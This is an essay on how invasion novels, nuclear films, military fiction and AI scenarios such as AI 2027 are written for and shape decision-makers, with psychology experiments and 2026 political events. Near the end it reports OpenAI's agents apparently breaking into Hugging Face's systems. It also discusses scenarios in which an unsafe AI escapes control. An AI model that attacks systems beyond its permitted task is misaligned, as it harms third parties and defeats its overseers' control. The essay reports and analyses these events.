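William Le Queux, a popular novelist, wrote *The Invasion of 1910* for the *Daily Mail*, which serialised it from March to July 1906. His main ally was Lord Roberts, a field marshal and national hero who wanted compulsory military service. In *Things I Know about Kings, Celebrities, and Crooks* (1923), Le Queux says that Roberts suggested putting the warning into a novel, planned the attack and the defence, and corrected every line of the manuscript. The novel's title page (Le Queux, 1906) credits Roberts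 only with an introductory letter. Le Queux is an unreliable witness. In the same memoir he claims to have discussed undetectable poisons with the murderer Dr Crippen, and to have obtained a secret speech in which the Kaiser announced his plan for war.

In the best-known story about the serial, which Morrison retells from the historian I. F. Clarke, Roberts and Le Queux toured southern and eastern England for four months to find the German army's most likely lines of attack. Lord Northcliffe, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, then told them that their strategy might be faultless but would be bad for circulation. He wanted the Germans to pass through every sizeable town and avoid "remote one-eyed country villages", where the paper could never sell many copies.

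If this happened, it is a direct case of an audience shaping a scenario, but the evidence is poor. Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, traces what appears to be the same story to a memoir Bernard Falk published in 1951, and notes that Falk does not say how he heard it. Le Queux mentions no change of route, but he had a motive to leave it out, since he boasted that no critic could find a flaw in the invasion plan. Even Roberts's part in the tour is uncertain, because Le Queux names two other officers as his helpers and does not clearly say that Roberts travelled with them.

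Northcliffe's other methods make the story believable. During the serial, advertisements in rival newspapers announced which districts the enemy would attack the next day, and men in German uniforms paraded through London. He had gone further in 1895, when he was still Alfred Harmsworth and was running for Parliament in Portsmouth as a Conservative. He bought a local newspaper and hired two writers to produce *The Siege of Portsmouth*, which ran daily before the election. The front page showed the town hall exploding, and the plot included well-known residents. One of them, a Crimean War veteran killed off in the story, wrote in to say he would have preferred to die by "an old-fashioned eighty-pounder".

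The Portsmouth serial is better evidence than the altered route because it doesn't depend on Falk's memory, and because the publisher fitted the characters as well as the places to his readers, who were shopkeepers and veterans rather than ministers. Putting these readers in the story sold it to them. Harmsworth still lost the election.

*The Invasion of 1910* also gives ordinary people more to do than Chesney did. German shells kill families in London while the government flounders, and a volunteer League of Defenders calls on millions of patriots to rise. Socialists, anarchists and labour agitators join in. Le Queux blames the disaster on public apathy as well as government incompetence. Roberts comes out best, since besieged Londoners regret that nobody listened to him. Citrini gave itself much the same role in its memo about 2028.

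Melby argues that invasion stories were popular because they included their readers in the experience, and that many people enjoyed them as spectacle. That would explain Le Queux's complaint that people devoured the battles, put the book down and thought of him as "a second-class Jules Verne". The history blog Airminded gives sales of more than a million copies in about two dozen languages, but Melby traces the million-copy claim to Le Queux himself.

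According to Le Queux, a Berlin publisher bought the German rights, rewrote the conclusion so that Germany won, and sold the result as a school prize for boys. This is almost a natural test of how readers shape a story, because the plot and the armies stayed the same while the readership and the ending changed. The evidence is again Le Queux's word, although this time he was reporting something that embarrassed him. The rewrite also affected who wins rather than who decides, so it supports only a loose version of the hypothesis that readers shape the cast.

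### From newspaper serial to secret service

On 13 March 1906, before the first instalment appeared, an MP asked the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, whether he could discourage a publication that might harm relations with other countries. According to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates, he answered that he was surprised to see the advertisement but did not know what step the government could take. Le Queux adds that the prime minister accused him of alarming "the more ignorant public at home" and then apologised in a private note.

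A committee had concluded in 1905 that no enemy could land a force big enough to threaten Britain's independence. In 1907, after the press campaigns, the government opened another inquiry, and Roberts gave evidence to it. The serial may have helped to reopen the question, but in October 1908 the new inquiry also rejected the case that an invasion was likely.

Le Queux had more success with spies. His next warning, *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), claimed that more than 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain. To publicise it, the *Weekly News* offered readers £10 for accounts of their own encounters with spies. According to Morrison, James Edmonds, an intelligence specialist at the War Office, had to give a government committee a list of known cases. He had very few, so he added material from the replies Le Queux had received. One entry, reported by "a well-known novelist", concerned a cyclist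 near Portsmouth who was looking at a map and swore in German when a car nearly hit him.

That year the committee's work led to the Secret Service Bureau, the forerunner of MI5 and MI6. German records show that the army of spies was imaginary. Still, this is the best-documented path from a story to a government decision of the four cases, because readers passed documents to a novelist, who passed them to an official, who passed them to a committee.

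It is still unclear how much the fiction contributed. Edmonds already believed in the spies and might have found other anecdotes. Richard Haldane, the war minister who chaired the committee, had told the House of Commons less than a year earlier that there was no evidence of a large spy network. In 1909 he wrote to Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister, that the stories reaching the War Office were "almost always ridiculous". He worried instead that a frightened public might object to sending the army overseas in a war. Morrison concludes that Haldane had changed his mind about the political climate rather than about the spies. Haldane also kept the new bureau tiny, with three people in its domestic section.

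### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film directed by Nicholas Meyer, shows a nuclear war as people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, experience it. About 100 million Americans watched when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Meyer wanted viewers to see what a nuclear war would do to people like them. The main characters include a surgeon, a farming family, students and an airman from a missile base. The war begins with a conflict over Germany, and the film leaves it unclear who fired first. Survivors hear the president only on the radio.

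Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, before it was broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is unusually good evidence of his reaction, because he wrote it the same day and had no audience to impress. It counts against any claim that powerful people respond only to stories about powerful people, since none of the film's characters in Lawrence, Kansas, holds a post anything like his.

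In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. On 18 November he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and said that his administration would present it as a reason to continue its existing policy. The secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC after the broadcast. Within days, the first of a new group of American missiles reached West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks about such weapons.

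People who credit the film with more than this cite Reagan's softer tone towards Moscow in a January 1984 speech and the 1987 treaty in which he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Meyer told an interviewer in 2010 that it was a myth that Reagan had sent him a telegram saying the film had played a part in the president's diplomacy, though the story is popular.

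The main objection to crediting the film with a large effect is that Reagan already held the relevant views before he saw it at Camp David. He had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and in April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He also had other reasons for alarm in autumn 1983. The Pentagon briefed him on its plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise in November may have made Soviet leaders fear a real attack. The treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it. The film may have strengthened Reagan's horror of nuclear war, but we can't tell from his diary how much it influenced his later policy.

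### Ghost Fleet

P. W. Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a former defence reporter, wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015) for readers much closer to the subject. In the novel, China and Russia attack the United States, blind its satellites, exploit sabotaged computer chips in its aircraft and occupy Hawaii. The Americans fight back with old warships taken out of storage. Singer and Cole wanted to warn the armed forces about weaknesses that reports had not made vivid, so they used hundreds of endnotes to connect the novel's weapons to real research.

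Most of the characters resemble those readers. A naval captain serves on the same ship as his estranged father, a retired petty officer, and marines lead an insurgency in Hawaii. Scientists, a billionaire, and Chinese and Russian officers also have parts, while elected politicians do little. Officers see people with jobs like theirs make choices that matter, as in a tabletop exercise, though the choices are mostly about how to fight rather than whether to fight.

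James Stavridis, a retired admiral and NATO's former military commander, endorsed the novel. Singer and Cole say that they briefed officials at the Pentagon and the White House on its lessons and that the armed services put it on reading lists, which would show that it got attention but not that it changed policy. The Pentagon later ran a programme for uncrewed ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord, but the shared name is weak evidence of the novel's influence, because sailors already used "ghost fleet" for ships in storage.

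Commissions are firmer evidence that officials liked the method. In 2023 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published eight short stories about future technology that it had hired Singer and Cole to write. The pair call such work "useful fiction". The commission doesn't show that any officer bought a different weapon or changed a plan as a result. A government that commissions a story can also choose its subject, as Gladstone could not with Chesney, and is unlikely to ask for one that attacks its own budget.

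The best-documented political use of *Ghost Fleet* was in Indonesia, where Singer and Cole had not tried to influence anyone. In 2017 Prabowo Subianto, then an opposition leader, cited the novel when he warned that foreign experts expected his country to cease to exist by 2030. The novel uses Indonesia's collapse as background, not as a forecast. Prabowo became president in 2024, but nothing suggests that he won because of the book.

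### Whether officials respond to themselves or to the victims

Reagan's diary is the clearest evidence that seeing the victims can move a leader. *Ghost Fleet* is the closest thing to evidence that readers respond to characters like themselves, because officers read a story about officers and officials then paid for more stories. But a private feeling and a commission are different kinds of response, and neither shows which cast would have affected the same reader more. The works also differ in medium, date and subject, whereas a controlled experiment can change the characters and keep the rest of the story the same.

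Although the narrator of *The Battle of Dorking* is a volunteer, Gladstone could recognise his own government as the one that lost the war. His case is therefore harder to classify, since he was responding at least partly to an unflattering picture of himself. Campbell-Bannerman had seen only an advertisement for *The Invasion of 1910* when he objected to it, so the characters can hardly have mattered to him.

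Historians of the British stories are cautious even about their overall effect. A. Michael Matin, whom Melby quotes, concedes that their influence on attitudes and policy "must remain largely in the realm of speculation". *Expert opinion and public pressure*, a chapter of Melby's book, argues that the stories had limited political influence despite their large readership.

The evidence is somewhat better for an indirect effect, in which officials respond to a story's readers. Gladstone answered Chesney in front of voters, Reagan's administration sent Shultz to speak to a television audience, and Haldane dismissed the stories but worried that they made the public nervous. If this account is right, a cast of ordinary people helps by attracting a mass audience, which gives a minister a reason to act even if he doesn't care about the characters.

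## What experiments show about readers who picture themselves in a scenario

Psychologists' experiments bear on two claims about casting readers as decision-makers. The first is that people who picture themselves in an event come to expect it and act accordingly, which would give writers a practical reason to put their readers in the plot. The second is that such casting harms readers' judgement, because they overestimate either how likely the story is or how much control they have over events.

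### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a former champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would earn a place in a major end-of-season match, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

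Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but their answers were no different from the others'. Carroll concluded that imagining was enough. He explained this by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likelier when it comes to mind more easily. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic* adds that he drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who thought that imagining an object resembles seeing it because in both cases expectations guide what a person takes in. An official who has imagined Chinese spies stealing an AI model may then pay more attention to news about spies.

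Carroll's students imagined events that happened to other people, but in 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine themselves winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Each group came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited householders to talk about cable television, then a new service. Some householders heard about its benefits, while others pictured themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, it signed up about 47 percent of those who had pictured themselves with the service and about 20 percent of the others.

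The cable study is good evidence for putting readers in the story, because the two groups learned much the same facts and the researchers measured what people bought. But a householder can subscribe without anyone's consent, while a president who wants to slow AI down needs companies and probably China to cooperate. The householders also pictured themselves as customers, not as the few people on whom everything depended. The study is therefore better evidence for making a story personal than for telling readers that the outcome depends on them.

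### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Two events together can't be more likely than either one of them. People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction error, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that professional forecasters are prone to it. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they divided 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended.

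They asked the same forecasters about oil, and put a similar question about a flood to some of 245 Canadian students. The table shows the average estimates. (They are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating.)

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
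| US oil consumption falls 30 percent | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion of Poland had a 0.5 percent chance and would lead to a suspension of relations one time in five. The chance of both is 0.5 percent times 0.2, or 0.1 percent. If a suspension had another 0.04 percent chance of happening for some other reason, its total chance would be 0.14 percent, which was the first group's average. The second group gave 0.47 percent to an invasion followed by a suspension, more than three times the first group's figure for a suspension from any cause.

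Since different people answered the two questions, no forecaster contradicted himself. The second group may have learned of a danger that the first had overlooked, which would make the first group's estimate the worse one. The oil question fits this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed whether judgements of this kind are errors, and Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* works through the long exchange claim by claim. Even if the second group did learn of a real danger, the forecasters' estimates still depended heavily on whether they had been told a story.

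Characters make the problem worse because they have motives. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked four possible findings from most to least probable. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, its average rank was 3.17. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, students ranked it as more probable, at 2.90 on average, although it excludes killings for any other reason. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive has this effect when it is plausible but would not have occurred to the reader. A writer who explains why a company head keeps a dangerous AI running supplies such a motive.

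Tversky and Kahneman also warn that stories are biased towards outcomes reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds. A careful plan may be just as likely to fail, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. A reader of *AI 2040* may therefore find the success of Plan A too easy to believe. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, and object mainly to using them to estimate probabilities.

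Some readers can correct the error when somebody points it out. In a problem about rolls of a die, most people preferred to bet on a longer sequence rather than on a shorter one contained in it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, 76 percent recognised the correct one. A similar argument worked much less well in a problem about a person's character and occupation, which is closer to what a scenario contains.

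Detail can mislead readers about any story, whether or not they appear in it. The forecasters in Istanbul, for example, would have had no part in invading Poland or recalling an ambassador. The effect of detail is therefore a weak reason to object to scenarios about officials in particular.

### Whose side the reader takes

Stories usually change minds only slightly. Braddock and Dillard pooled earlier experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis and found correlations of about 0.17 to 0.23 between receiving a narrative and changes in beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

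One way stories persuade is through identification, in which a reader adopts a character's goals and point of view. In a 2012 experiment by de Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues, 120 people each read one of two versions of a story about two characters with opposing goals, with each version following a different character's perspective. The perspective affected which character readers identified with and what attitudes they held afterwards, and identification helped to explain the effect on attitudes.

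So a writer can win sympathy for a position by choosing whose viewpoint to use. But this experiment varied the perspective, not whether the character had the reader's job or held power, so it doesn't show that a minister needs to read about ministers. A president was moved by a film about people in Kansas, which suggests that leaders don't need to see characters who share their job. *AI 2027* makes little use of viewpoint at its decisive moment, because it doesn't show the committee's vote from any member's perspective. A company head may recognise his job in the story without identifying with anyone who holds it.

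A story's viewpoint can also influence people outside government. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) ran an online experiment on the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law, with about 6,000 people. Some participants learned about the law, which strengthened their belief that government responds to citizens, but by only 0.07 standard deviations. Others watched a short fictional story about climate campaigners, loosely presented as the background to the law, which strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the information would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and the story to about the 69th.

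The story also made people look for information about climate marches 54 percent more and give 19 percent more to lobbying organisations, whereas the facts about the law had no effect on such advocacy. Page and colleagues offer evidence that both beliefs and emotions may have been responsible. Of these studies, this one best supports putting effective citizens in AI scenarios, because it suggests that a story in which campaigning works can lead people to campaign.

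The experiment is less useful for deciding which characters to put in charge, because the story was more dramatic than the information and also had different people in it. No group watched a version in which a senator saved the climate alone. A story that makes people more confident in protest may also make them overconfident. The law did pass, but the campaign in the film was fictional.

### Power and the feeling of control

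Illusory control is the mistaken belief that one can influence something. Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues published four experiments in 2009 on whether power produces it. In one, 38 people recalled a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or something unrelated. The experimenters then offered a reward for predicting the roll of a die and let each person choose who would roll it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll it themselves, compared with 58 percent of those who had recalled lacking power and 69 percent of those who had recalled something unrelated.

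Each group had only about 13 people, so the gap between the powerful group and the comparison group comes to about four people. Choosing to roll a die also doesn't prove that someone expects to control the result, because rolling may just be more fun than watching. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control*, a press release for the study, applied the idea that power creates an illusion of control to chief executives who overpay for mergers and to the world's most powerful leaders. The idea may be right about them, but the die experiment is poor evidence that it is.

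Three years later, in *Power and overconfident decision-making*, Fast and other colleagues studied something closer to real decisions. Across five experiments, they asked people to recall having power, measured their power at work, or assigned them to powerful roles. Power led to overconfident decisions that lost money. The link disappeared when powerful people were not thinking about their power. If that result holds, an essay that reminds powerful readers of their position, for example by telling them how few they are, could make them overconfident.

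It is uncertain whether these results would replicate. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of attempts to replicate psychology experiments. Its page for *Psychological Science*, the journal that published the 2009 study, has no entry for that study. The page lists eight papers from the same year, and every recorded attempt succeeded for only two of them. That rate is discouraging, although researchers tend to repeat findings they already doubt.

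Related experiments have mostly failed to replicate. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to change how people think or behave. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was practically zero. Asking someone to write about having power is less subtle than most such cues, so these results are only indirect evidence about that method. But when other researchers tested 603 people on golf and similar tasks, they also found little of the improvement that Burgmer and Englich had attributed to feeling powerful.

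In defense of the power experiments, Lammers and colleagues (2017) argue that the effects of recalling power shrink or even reverse when people find it hard to think of an example. A student who struggles to remember ever being in charge may end up feeling powerless. The effect could be stronger in a president, who would have no such trouble. But researchers can test this explanation only if they measure ease of recall before they look at the results, because otherwise they could use it to excuse any failed experiment.

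A much larger set of experiments casts doubt on a related idea, that merely having a choice makes people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six in a lottery or received three at random. Those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

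Choice did occasionally seem to raise confidence. Klusowski and colleagues traced this to people who already believed some options were luckier and chose those when they could. Similarly, an official who finishes a scenario convinced that everything depends on her may have thought so before she opened it, and may have opened it for that reason.

Early success has better experimental support as a source of illusory control. In a 1975 experiment, Langer and Roth had people predict coin tosses and arranged for some to win more often at the start. FORRT lists one successful and one mixed replication from 2022, both online. As in the original, people who won early rated their ability to predict the tosses more highly, though the effect was smaller than the researchers had expected. Many ministers and company founders reached their positions through a run of successes, so their careers may have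 inflated their sense of control more than any scenario could.

Nobody can influence a fair coin, so any belief in control over it is false. But the head of an AI company has some control over how fast AI advances, and nobody knows exactly how much. A scenario that makes him feel more powerful could be correcting an underestimate.

### Tests on elected officials

Students and online volunteers may not respond as politicians do. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, therefore worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received a story, expert information or, for comparison, a description of the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted how many recipients clicked links, signed up for a webinar and attended it.

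Stories increased engagement by 34 percent compared with the description of the think tank, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Both approaches were more effective in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI. These outcomes measure attention rather than persuasion. A staffer may have clicked instead of the legislator, and a legislator can attend a webinar and still vote against what it recommends.

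The comparison between competition and ethics bears on how AI scenarios present the race with China. Kokotajlo defended his group's emphasis on the race as a way to start from what Washington already cares about. Yet Schiff and Schiff found that an ethical framing engaged state legislators as much as an economic one, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an article about the experiment, adds that this was true regardless of party. State legislators don't run foreign policy, so people in the White House might respond differently. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that politicians will only read about AI if the story has a rival in it.

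Stories can also backfire. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested the advocates' usual advice, to tell a story, on state legislators and found that narratives can undermine their support for early childcare policies. Officials already hold views on most subjects, and a story gives them details to object to.

None of these experiments told officials that the outcome depended on them. Researchers could test the effect of telling them by sending one group of legislators a scenario in which a legislature's vote decides the outcome, and another group the same scenario with a company head making the choice. They could then compare how many legislators in each group sponsored a bill. Lobbying researchers have already used sponsorship as a measure in this way, after randomly selecting which legislators a lobbyist would brief.

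### Feeling responsible, and for what

People are probably more likely to act when they believe nobody else will. In a 1968 experiment, Darley and Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Aschenbrenner's warning that no crack team is coming may motivate people in the same way, which would be a benefit of the warning if the danger is real.

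But the students all knew that the right response was to get help, whereas readers of AI scenarios disagree about what would help. Lammers and colleagues summarise earlier research in which powerful people acted more often, negotiated more assertively and expressed their true attitudes more freely. If that research is sound, telling a reader that she is decisive should make her more likely to do whatever she was already inclined to do. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory would race, and someone who mainly fears the AI would slow down.

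Householders who pictured themselves watching cable television could act on the idea only by subscribing. A president who pictures himself in charge of superintelligence can as easily imagine winning the race as stopping it. Tabletop exercises give this some support, since imminent safety concerns never led a team in Intelligence Rising to hold back the most advanced AI.

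## Whether writing for decision-makers distorts forecasts and hides other ways to act

Authors who write a scenario with a president in mind may forecast badly, which can mislead him even if the scenario doesn't make him more confident. They might make the story branch at a decision he can make even though something else matters more, let him choose freely while predicting what everyone else will do, or leave out the people who could stop him.

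### Branching where the reader can act

A story can branch at any uncertain event, but authors who want to be useful will prefer one that their readers can influence, and readers may then assume that this event matters most. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes another uncertain event in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain has only a few months to check whether its new approach has made the AI safe. Nobody can be sure, but the approach works. The story could have branched again there, with an ending in which the committee slows down and the AI kills everyone anyway. Officials who see only the two published endings may conclude that the vote decides the outcome, when the authors think slowing down only improves the odds.

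Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing two endings. The team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions led to it. They worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident, and they thought that two would appeal to "a wider range of audiences". That last reason concerns readers, but it doesn't explain why a committee chooses between the endings. The team also spent some time on an ending in which humanity gets much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but they couldn't write one that seemed realistic. The published slowdown is therefore partly a fallback from a more ambitious version.

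There is a good reason to branch a scenario on the reader's decision. Decision-makers need to know how the results of their options differ, and this structure shows them directly. Adding more branch points soon makes a scenario unreadable. With little effort, authors could reduce the false impression by listing a few other events that might have changed the ending, with a rough probability for each. This would also address part of Huang's complaint about hidden choices.

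### One free choice among many forecasts

*AI 2040* assumes that the US government adopts Plan A and forecasts how others respond. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should by default treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction. The president is therefore the only character whose choices can be assumed rather than predicted. A real president who liked Plan A would still have to deal with his party, donors and Congress, and forecasters could estimate what he would do just as they estimate what China would do.

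A forecast of the president's choice would be little use to the president. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know what will happen with it and without it, not that she has a 30 percent chance of taking it. The forecast is useful to other people, such as an investor or a Chinese official who wants to know how likely the United States is to slow down. A story that gives a president sound advice can therefore be a poor guide for everyone else, unless it states separately how likely the choice is, as *AI 2040* does.

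They also limited that freedom. Kokotajlo said they avoided recommendations that amounted to "Listen to us and do everything we say forever" and looked for steps they could at least imagine a government taking.

A subtler problem is that whatever leads to a decision can also affect other actors. A committee that votes to slow down has probably seen stronger evidence against the AI, or faces an angrier public, than one that votes to carry on. Those conditions would also affect Congress and rival companies, so authors who change only the vote will get some of the consequences wrong. The two endings of *AI 2027* have this weakness, since Kokotajlo and colleagues started both from roughly the same premises.

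### Leaving out people who can say no

By February 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is trying to stay on good terms with the White House, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "basically the only actor" still able to stop the company. But a judge could at least delay OpenBrain by granting an injunction, and so could a utility by refusing to connect a data centre.

The simplest defence of a small cast is that it is easier to forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that authors have an 80 percent chance of predicting each actor's behaviour correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Their chance of getting every actor right would be 51 percent with three actors and 11 percent with ten. A small cast also helps keep a scenario short, and Kokotajlo has said that the team was "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low".

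An actor left out of a scenario can still affect what happens. A scenario that never mentions the courts implies that they will change nothing, which can be wrong. Lifland told AXRP about a similar problem. If an extreme event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52 percent. An author who writes the most likely development for each month will therefore produce a future with too few surprises, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few. The same arithmetic applies to a dozen minor actors who each have a small chance of changing the course of events.

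Speed is a stronger reason for leaving people out of a scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that if things move as fast as in the scenario, there won't be time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, and company insiders would determine whether the AI is safe. This argument depends on the scenario's dates, some of which have now passed, rather than on its audience.

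### The cast of 2025 and 2026 against the record

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 early the following year, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the 85 percent they had predicted.

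At 65 percent of the pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Progress may have sped up since. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that the length of coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Even if he is right that companies are as likely as not to automate AI research by the end of 2028, the Congress elected in November 2026 would probably have more than a year to pass a law first. The argument that legislators have no time is therefore weaker than it looked in the story, where the committee votes in October 2027.

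*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* covers technology, revenue and computing power. It does not assess the politics or the cast, and the scenario's chapters on 2025 contain little of either. It also can't assess safety claims very well yet. A commenter on the LessWrong copy observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until "something goes properly wrong".

One of the grades does affect the cast. Kokotajlo's team had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but in early 2026 AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were within two months of one another. A single committee can decide everything only if its company is clearly ahead, because if three companies are level and one slows down, the other two carry on.

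For 2026 itself, the cast can be compared with events directly.

| Actor | Part in *AI 2027* up to the end of 2026 | Part in real events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenBrain leads and uses AI to speed up its research | OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| US government | The Pentagon buys more from OpenBrain | Halted a deployment of Claude, and in September agreed a voluntary accord with six technology companies |
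| China's government | Starts merging the country's AI research and plans to steal a model | Agreed to talks with the United States about AI |
| Companies outside the race | Use AI products | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| AI company staff | OpenBrain's safety team doubts that its training has worked | Employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Voters and protesters | March in Washington | Made data centres an election issue |
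| State legislators | None | Authors of AI laws in three states ran for Congress, and two won |
| European Union | None | The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models |

The first three rows support the authors. Company heads, the White House and Beijing made the most prominent decisions of the year, and most of them were voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the companies that signed the September accord promised to police themselves, with outside auditors.

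Events outside that group prompted some of these decisions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's report, the company worked out four days later that its agents had probably done it. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of the danger when an insider leaks a memo in October 2027. In reality, a victim spoke up first, more than a year earlier, and the story has no character resembling Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the incident was more egregious than anything the team had predicted for 2026.

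A larger cast would not have corrected the political mistake he acknowledged, though, because his team had included the right people but misjudged how they would get on. He had expected the leading AI company to capture the Trump administration, as OpenBrain does in the story. Instead, the administration fought with Anthropic and was more willing to "bring the foot down on the companies" than he had expected, although he added that capture might still happen.

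The comparison is also a little unfair to *AI 2027*. Its chapter on late 2026 is only a few paragraphs long, so it may omit state laws for brevity, not because they seemed unimportant. The newcomers in the table also have not yet forced a company to stop training a model. The Commission's power to fine companies, for example, matters only if they expect the Commission to use it.

### What the midterms added

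Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the 10,000 protesters of late 2026 but do not mention that November's congressional elections. In the real elections, Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, two states where companies are building many data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both candidates drew on voters' unease about the facilities to beat Republican incumbents.

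It is hard to say how many votes AI changed, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Miller and colleagues mention that national conditions were strongly against Republicans. But voters' unease about AI is well documented. In an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

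The evidence from campaign money is more mixed. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen is among the backers of Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules. Anthropic has given money to Public First, which wants stricter ones.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
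|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

On these figures from NDTV Profit, the opponents of regulation did better, but many of their candidates held safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the candidates it backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the AI groups' largest general election spending was on a Republican senator who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Even before the vote, a bipartisan backlash had led the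 groups to change tactics, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

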